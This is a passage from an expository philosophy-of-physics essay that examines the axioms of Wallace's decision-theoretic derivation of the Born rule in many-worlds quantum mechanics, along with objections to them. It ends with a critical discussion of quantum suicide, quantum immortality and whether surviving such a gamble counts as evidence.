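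Mandolesi raises a different objection, about the meaning of "reward". If a reward is something like cash, an idle measurement leaves it unchanged, but the agent may still care whether the measurement happens. If a reward is a set of states among which she has no preference, branching indifference is true almost by definition. But this definition only moves the dispute to another axiom, *branching availability*, which requires an act that splits her branch and keeps her within the same reward. If she cares about splitting, no such act exists.

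Wilson's own defence relies on a different metaphysics, in which branches are parallel worlds that never share a past, and each is a separate possibility. The agent lives in one of them, and "actual" refers to that one, much as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. She cares whether she actually gets the prize. Extra branching only adds to the ways she might get it, as would a hidden device displaying a random number she will never read.

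This is the most convincing of the three defences for anyone who accepts the picture behind it. But Wilson says that the physics also permits the ordinary picture of splitting worlds, and that the choice between them has to rest on which is more useful overall. Someone who believes in many-worlds and thinks the other branches are equally actual could still reject branching indifference without making a mistake about physics.

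### Diachronic consistency

Wallace defends this axiom by appeal to agency. Almost any plan takes time to carry out, and it is the agent's successors who do so. He concedes that an isolated conflict between an agent and its successors might not be irrational. But agents branch trillions of times per second, and he argues that if such conflict were general, nobody could act.

*Has the Born rule been proven?* answers with the example of an "Egalitarian", who wants his successors to do equally well. He prefers a game that pays $2 or $3 with equal weight to one that pays $1 or $4, although both are worth $2.50 on average. He is like a grandfather who wants his grandchildren to do equally well, though each of his children cares only about their own child. Nobody would call the grandfather irrational. A Born-rule agent also cares about something her successors don't, namely the weights of their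 branches. The paper also denies that agency would collapse, because an agent doesn't make trillions of decisions per second, however often she branches. Kent rejects that claim too.

Wallace's concession is awkward because his proof needs the axiom to hold without exception. His argument from agency is still strong against branch counting, since idle branching happens constantly and would keep changing the value of every bet. The argument is weaker against an Egalitarian who uses equality only to break ties, because such an agent would rarely be in conflict with his successors. However, this agent violates *solution continuity*, since a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and reverse his preference.

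The part of the axiom about rankings within each branch, Mandolesi's branch independence, needs a separate defence. He points out that Wallace argues only against conflict over time. Branch independence is a many-worlds version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which is controversial even in ordinary decision theory. Mandolesi considers these games, each using spins with equal weights for up and down:

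- A pays $1,000 on "up" and costs $100 on "down".
- B pays $1,000 on "up" and nothing on "down".
- C is B, except that the loser goes on to play A.

Suppose the agent would choose A over doing nothing. The loser in B would then want to play A, which would turn B into C, so diachronic consistency requires the original agent to prefer C to B. Under the Born rule she should, since C is worth $725 and B is worth $500. But an agent who cannot compare sets of branches knows only that both games produce some successors with $1,000, and that C also produces one who has lost $100. To prefer C, she must think the winners count for more in C than in B. Mandolesi argues that this already assumes some measure of how much branches count, though not a particular one.

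A natural reply for Wallace is that if the agent refuses C, she denies one successor a bet he wants without benefiting any other successor. Whether this reply is decisive depends on whether an agent may care about the whole pattern of outcomes, and Price and Wallace disagree about that.

### State supervenience

Wallace says that two acts which leave the agent's branch in the same state don't differ in any way that should matter to her. He adds that caring only about the final state is the counterpart of branching indifference for choices over time. He supports both with the same argument, that there is no real branching history to care about below a certain level of detail.

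Jansson argues in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability* that Wallace's axiom is defensible only if we already assume something about probability. The axiom does not follow from the view that everything about an agent, including her preferences, depends on her physical state. That view ties her preferences to the state she is in when she chooses, whereas the axiom ties them to the states her acts would produce. Two agents with different pasts might be able to produce the same final states and still have different evidence about how to value them.

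In Jansson's single-world example, Cyra watches 1,000 flips of a chancy coin. She bets on heads if 900 land heads, but would have bet on tails if 900 had landed tails with the coin set up in exactly the same way. The chance depends only on the set-up, so it is the same in both cases, but either bet is reasonable because she doesn't know the chance.

Everley is her many-worlds counterpart. She knows that "up" and "down" have equal weights, but on her unusual branch 900 of 1,000 measurements have given "up", and she bets on "up" with a confidence of 0.9. If she knew that the weights were chances, she would be making the same mistake as a gambler who expects a fair coin to continue a run of heads. But Wallace can't assume that she knows the weights are chances, because he is trying to prove that they are.

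The equal-weight step of the proof needs less than the full axiom. It compares two games available to one agent with a single past, and after the erasures both games end in the same state. Everley has the same evidence about both games, so her evidence can't explain why she prefers one of them. She would have to say that the branch with the prize deserves 0.9 of her confidence if it came from "up" and 0.1 if it came from "down", although the final states are identical. Jansson is willing to allow this, because on some philosophical theories chances depend on the pattern of past results as well as on the final state. This is harder to accept than Jansson's case about agents with different pasts. But the proof also requires successors with different pasts to value the same bets alike, and Jansson's objection applies in full to that requirement.

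### Continuity and erasure

Wallace defends *solution continuity* on the ground that no physical agent can distinguish acts with unlimited precision. Mandolesi thinks this limit could just as well leave an agent unable to decide. Suppose an atom is prepared with spin up, and a bet pays $1,000 on "up" and costs $1,000,000 on "down". No preparation is perfect, so even this seemingly safe bet will have a "down" branch of tiny weight, and the agent has no reason to ignore that branch until the Born rule is established.

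*Has the Born rule been proven?* gives an extreme example, the "Stoic". Whatever game he plays, there will be a branch of tiny weight in which all the money in the universe tunnels into his pocket, and he expects to end up there. He is therefore indifferent between all games, and satisfies all of Wallace's axioms. Mandolesi's extra axiom, that the agent must prefer something to something else, excludes him. Still, the example shows that continuity alone doesn't force an agent to neglect branches of tiny weight.

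The case against the deviant agents depends on *erasure*, which is an assumption about the available acts rather than a rule of rationality. Branches stay separate because their surroundings keep records of what happened, in scattered light and displaced air molecules. Erasure requires acts that take branches with different records to exactly the same state. Mandolesi objects that if the records are as durable as decoherence requires, the states reachable from one branch should hardly overlap with those reachable from another. If no erasing acts exist, an agent can prefer a prize on "up" to a prize on "down" without valuing the same final state in two ways. Wallace can treat erasure as an idealisation, but then he needs a reason why preferences about ideal acts should bind an agent who can never perform them.

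### Whether the argument is circular

All of the axioms take for granted that there are branches, and many-worlds relies on decoherence to supply them. Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that this makes the derivation circular. After a spin measurement, the surroundings are in one state if the result was "up" and another if it was "down". These two states are almost perfectly distinguishable, but not quite. If we describe the surroundings using two perfectly distinguishable states, f₁ and f₂, the total state has four terms:

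large |up; f₁⟩ + tiny |up; f₂⟩ + tiny |down; f₁⟩ + large |down; f₂⟩.

To get two clean branches, we have to ignore the terms with very low weight. In a theory with collapse, we can ignore them because they are very improbable. But in many-worlds they are as real as the others, and the reason for treating low weight as low probability is supposed to come from Wallace's theorem, which already assumes the branches.

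Baker considers the argument that, because a term of zero weight doesn't exist and so surely has probability zero, a term of nearly zero weight should perhaps have a probability of nearly zero. He replies that an event with a tiny weight doesn't "approximately" fail to happen, because there are branches where it happens.

Wallace answers that "small" here needn't mean "improbable". He argues that, given how quantum states evolve, the size of the difference between two states is a natural measure of how far a system has been disturbed. Branches are patterns that survive slight disturbances, and a pattern that didn't survive them would be only an illusion. This answer has some force, because the Schrödinger equation never makes a small difference between two states grow.

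But the mathematical size of a difference may not show how much it matters physically. Dawid and Thébault (2015), in *Many worlds*, point out that physicists don't ignore the early universe just because its time coordinate is small. One has to know what a small number measures before neglecting it, and they think these terms can only measure probability. Mandolesi adds that this approximation discards entire worlds, whereas approximations in other theories get a quantity slightly wrong.

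Saunders argues that a sharply peaked wave can follow a classical path even if no one interprets the height of the peak as a probability. Other defenders add that amplitudes can cancel while interference is strong, so their squares couldn't be ordinary probabilities at that stage. Dawid and Thébault (2025), in *Decoherence and Probability*, reply that the resemblance between decohered quantum mechanics and a classical theory is a good reason to suspect that small amplitudes are negligible, but doesn't explain why they are. They think the explanation needs some broader notion of probability within quantum theory itself. Wallace avoids an explicit appeal to the Born rule by treating branches as stable patterns, but he still has to explain why a pattern that is unstable under small disturbances isn't real.

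### What the theorem adds

Accepting all the axioms doesn't settle what the theorem achieves. Wallace and Saunders think it justifies the Principal Principle, which has to be a postulate in ordinary physics. Brown and Ben Porath deny this in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*. The principle is about objective chance, while the theorem is about weights and preferences. To get from the theorem to the principle, Wallace has to rely on his view that chance is whatever plays the principle's role.

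Brown and Ben Porath also discuss whether the theorem is redundant. Physicists accepted quantum theory because the frequencies they observed agreed with the Born rule. Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold have argued that an agent in a branching world can learn from frequencies much as anyone else does, and can treat the link between weights and betting as part of the theory under test. If so, an agent who has come to accept the theory already bets by the weights. Wallace regards simply postulating the link as an acceptable fallback. Unusual branches seem to strengthen the case that the theorem is redundant, because the evidence someone like Everley has would never have led her to the Born rule.

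Dawid and Thébault (2014) raise a related problem in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*. If physicists found an isotope that persistently decayed at a rate contrary to the Born rule, they would reject ordinary quantum mechanics. But many-worlds implies that every possible record occurs on some branch, and the theorem concerns only how to bet, so the data would contradict neither. Wallace could add a rule that forbids betting against good inductive evidence. An agent who studied the isotope would then have no permissible bet, because the theorem would require betting by the Born rule and the new rule would rule it out. Wallace maintains that his approach allows evidence to count against many-worlds, and he extends the decision theory to agents who are unsure whether many-worlds is true.

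Unlike the postulate, the theorem, if sound, gives a reason to bet by the weights rather than by some other quantity. But this is an advantage only if the axioms are more credible than the postulate. Given the objections to branching indifference and state supervenience, it is hard to argue that this holds for every agent who believes in many-worlds, though it may hold for one who cares only about what happens within each branch.

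Wallace's proof represents the universe by a pure state, which a single wave function describes. In *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, Chua and Chen (2025) extend the derivation to a universe whose fundamental state is mixed, which requires a density matrix to describe. They explain how branching works in this setting and carry over the decision-theoretic argument for the Born rule, along with arguments from an agent's uncertainty about which branch she is on. Physicists usually treat ignorance about the initial state of the universe as a classical source of probability, separate from the quantum probabilities given by the Born rule. In a mixed-state universe, both can come from the weights of branches.

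## What the derivation says about quantum suicide

One deviant rule concerns the agent's own death. Suppose a quantum event leaves her dead in some branches and alive, perhaps richer, in the others. If many-worlds is true, she is certain to have a surviving successor, however small the weight of the branches where she lives. The physicist Euan Squires pointed out that nobody can observe their own instant death. Survival is the only result she could see, so from her point of view its probability seems to be 1. Philosophers call this thought experiment quantum suicide. Quantum immortality is the idea that she should always expect to survive it.

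An agent who acts on this idea follows the survivor-only rule. She ignores the branches in which she is dead, rescales the other weights so that they add up to one, and maximises expected utility using the rescaled weights. O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, separates the question of whether she should accept such a gamble from the question of whether surviving one would give her evidence for many-worlds.

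### The case for counting only survivors

The philosopher Peter Lewis argued in 2000 that believers in the many-minds interpretation, a close relative of many-worlds, ought to accept a quantum suicide gamble. In his example, an agent can either take a 50% risk of death or refuse and face a significant chance of a bad but not fatal punishment. If she judges acts by what happens to her successors, accepting looks better, because her only successor will be unharmed. Peter Lewis thought this absurd and offered it as an objection to the interpretation. The physicist Max Tegmark had accepted in 1998 that such an agent should expect to survive.

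David Lewis reached the same conclusion in a 2001 lecture. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his reason, that nobody should expect being dead "to any degree at all, because there is no such experience". He found this terrifying because many-worlds guarantees survival in some branch but not good health, so a believer should expect to go on living in an ever worse condition. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, notes that Lewis saw this as a reason to wish the theory false, not a reason to believe it false.

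A small calculation supports Lewis's worry. Put death at utility 0, the agent's present life at 0.6 and a prize at 1. Suppose a gamble leads to death on a weight of 0.9, to lasting injury with utility 0.1 on a weight of 0.09, and to the prize on the remaining 0.01. Its survivor-only value is

(0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.19,

so even a survivor-only agent should refuse. The argument for accepting needs an idealised case, in which the losing branches contain no injured survivors and death comes too fast to notice. Real dangers are not like that. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre has warned that it would be extremely foolish and selfish to let the idea guide any real decision about life and death.

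Tegmark and Peter Lewis have both moved away from the conclusion. Tegmark now expects only the normal chance of survival, because the survivor has much less weight than the agent started with. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) similarly argues that one successor's death adds nothing to another's weight. A winner on a branch of weight 0.5 still has weight 0.5 after the loser dies, but the survivor-only rule treats her as if she had weight 1. Peter Lewis wrote in 2016 that the immortality argument depends on asking which branch one will end up on. He thinks this question belongs with branch counting, and that Wallace's approach is the more promising account of probability.

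### The conflict with Wallace's axioms

The following example is not Wallace's, but it uses only his axioms. A measurement has two results of equal weight, and the utilities are the same as before. The agent compares four acts:

| Act | Winner gets | Loser gets | Born-rule value | Survivor-only value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prize | Death | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Prize | Status quo | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Status quo | Status quo | 0.6 | 0.6 |
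| 4 | Status quo | Death | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Act 1 is taking the gamble and act 3 is refusing it. A Born-rule agent refuses, since 0.5 is less than 0.6, while a survivor-only agent accepts. The Born-rule agent would accept if the prize had a weight above 0.6, as would an agent in a single world offered the same odds.

Acts 1 and 2 differ only in what happens to the loser, and the survivor-only agent prefers the one in which the loser dies. She would even accept a smaller prize, worth 0.9, if the loser died instead of carrying on as before.

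To apply *diachronic consistency*, we need to know how the loser ranks certain death against the status quo. The survivor-only rule gives no answer, because certain death leaves no branches to average over. But the agent breaks the axiom wherever the loser ranks it:

- **Below the status quo.** The loser would rather live, and the winner gets the prize either way. The original agent should therefore prefer act 2 to act 1, but she prefers act 1.
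- **Level with it.** Neither successor has a preference, so the original agent should be indifferent between acts 1 and 2. She still prefers act 1.
- **Above it.** Her preference for act 1 over act 2 is now consistent. But the loser also prefers act 4 to act 3, and the winner gets the status quo either way, so the original agent should prefer act 4. She values both at 0.6.

The agent can't reply that the loser's fate doesn't matter to her, because she cares whether a loser who is going to live gets the prize or the status quo.

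A survivor-only agent who ranks certain death below the status quo also violates *solution continuity*, as does an agent who counts only the best-off successor. If we replace death with the prize on a branch with a weight of one in a billion, the survivor-only value is 1, which is higher than the value of the status quo, so a tiny change reverses the agent's preference.

Defenders of quantum immortality might object that instant death leaves no losing successor to disagree with the original agent. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that timing could matter, because a successor who lives briefly before dying has experiences to look forward to, while one who never wakes up has none. O'Brien restricts his argument to cases without a delay, because during a delay the agent wouldn't know which branch she was on and couldn't be certain of surviving. However, if an act with a short delay and an act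 without one end in the same state, *state supervenience* requires her to value them equally, so the argument about the loser applies to both.

She could also reject *diachronic consistency*, as several critics of Wallace do. Wallace allows for isolated conflicts between an agent and her successors. He describes someone who copies himself, sends the copy to do a dangerous job, and takes steps to stop the copy from shirking it. He calls this arguably callous but not irrational. A single quantum gamble might be a conflict of this kind. But almost everything people do carries some risk of death, and an agent who followed the survivor-only rule consistently would ignore that risk. She would then be in constant conflict with her successors, which Wallace says makes agency impossible.

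### Whether death belongs in the ranking

All three cases in the example assume that the loser ranks death. The agent can reject this assumption by denying that death is a reward to be ranked. *Ordering* requires her to rank every available act, so she must also say that Wallace's decision theory doesn't cover acts that kill her. The theorem then gives her no reason to refuse the gamble.

O'Brien defends a version of this escape by arguing that "What should I expect?" can mean two things. If it means "What will happen?", the Born rule applies to death as it does to anything else. But it can also mean "In which futures will I find myself?", and then branches without the agent are irrelevant. He compares this to asking what sort of home one could give a child, where futures with no child are left out rather than counted as bad homes. The agent may still refuse the gamble out of concern for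 her family, since O'Brien limits the survivor-only rule to the value she gets from her own experiences. But if she asks only about that value, he thinks Wallace's proof "begins too late" to settle the matter, because it takes for granted which outcomes have a value.

In *The Emergent Multiverse*, Wallace says that his objections to quantum immortality "fall short of being a knock-down refutation" because death is philosophically complicated. One objection is that if the impossibility of experiencing death were a reason not to expect it, it would also be a reason in a single world. O'Brien replies that only many-worlds provides a survivor who continues the agent's mental life.

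Wallace also argues that an agent who prefers certain life to certain death must prefer life on the heavy branches and death on the light ones to the reverse. Nearly everyone has the first preference, so anyone who accepts the axioms will find the conclusion hard to avoid. To resist it, the agent has to say that death is bad when it happens in every branch but doesn't count when a successor survives elsewhere. She would then care about the pattern of outcomes across branches, as the egalitarian does. The theorem wouldn't apply to her, because she can't give all her successors the reward "dead while another successor lives".

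Whether she has any good reason for this attitude is a separate question. Papineau considers three possible reasons for counting only the branches that contain successors, and rejects them all.

The first is that only experiences have value. Papineau replies that he can reasonably care whether his secret garden flourishes after his death, even if nobody will ever see it. Besides, if a future is valuable because of the experiences in it, a future without them is worse, and expected utility depends only on comparisons between futures. The same reasoning would also imply that an agent in a single world should ignore the risk of death.

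Peter Lewis claims that an agent with only one successor should rescale that successor's probability to 100%. Papineau calls this premature. The survivor will be certain of having survived, but the agent has to decide before the gamble, when the probability is still 50%. O'Brien answers that many-worlds contains only weights before the gamble, and that the dispute is about how to turn those weights into expectations. That reply is fair, but it doesn't support rescaling.

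The third is that branches may exist only where there are minds to experience them. On that view there would be no branch in which the agent is dead. But in the versions of many-worlds that rely on decoherence, branches form whether or not anyone is there. Papineau adds that if branches depended on minds, the theory would imply that there is no danger in acts that would probably destroy all sentient life.

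O'Brien reports two reasons for refusing quantum suicide that the physicist Sean Carroll gives in *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019). The first is that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, and the branches where it happens are as real as the others. The second is that the successors after a split are different people, so one successor's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. This second reason is closer to Price's view than to Wallace's, because a Born-rule agent lets gains on one branch outweigh losses on another and would accept a small enough risk of death for a large enough prize.

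O'Brien thinks the choice ultimately depends on which attitude people could live with. He imagines a civilisation that relies on reactors which, according to its best physics, should destroy everything within minutes, without warning. Decades pass and its members are still alive. He expects that most of them would lose their fear and come to believe in quantum immortality. He may be right, but we can only ask the survivors, and their calm after surviving tells us little about whether the reactors were worth building. O'Brien accepts that most of the successors are dead and have no preferences, and concludes that it is unclear how *diachronic consistency* applies.

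### Survival as evidence

Suppose an agent survives ten gambles in a row, each with equal weight on life and death. If the quantum state collapses at random, her chance of surviving was 1 in 1,024. If many-worlds is true, it was certain that some successor would survive. David Lewis concluded that the survivor would have excellent evidence against collapse. Her friends would have no such evidence, because under many-worlds the branches in which they see her alive have a total weight of 1/1,024, the same as her chance of surviving under collapse.

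In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau (2004) argues that the difficulties Lewis raises about probability in many-worlds are insubstantial. As O'Brien explains, Papineau holds that the survivor's evidence is that she herself survived, not just that somebody did, and that this is no more likely on many-worlds than on any other interpretation.

O'Brien objects that this commits Papineau to a particular view of personal identity. Many Everettians follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters and that there is no further fact about which successor is really the agent. On this view, only one person is left after the gamble for "I" to refer to, so "I am the survivor" is trivially true and the agent learns nothing from it. O'Brien thinks Papineau needs something like David Lewis's account, on which two people share a past and only one of them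 was ever going to survive.

Greaves and Myrvold's approach to evidence may offer a way to reach Papineau's conclusion without this. On their approach, ten survivals favour neither theory, because they had a weight of 1/1,024 under many-worlds and a chance of 1/1,024 under collapse. A defender of quantum immortality would have to explain why evidence should work differently when the other possible result is death. Wallace says the issue has no bearing on the case for many-worlds, because quantum suicide remains only a thought experiment.

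O'Brien also compares Papineau's argument with a dispute about why the constants of physics permit life. Some philosophers explain this by supposing there are many universes with different constants. Roger White replied that other universes don't make it more likely that this one permits life. O'Brien argues that Papineau's argument and White's objection either both succeed or both fail, which is awkward for Papineau, Carroll and Wallace, who have all shown sympathy for such explanations.

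Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, applies similar reasoning to the existence of life. If histories that contain life are rare enough, life would be surprising with only one history but not with many. Unlike in quantum suicide, nobody was around beforehand to estimate their own chance of surviving. Papineau's objection therefore doesn't carry over directly, though White's does.
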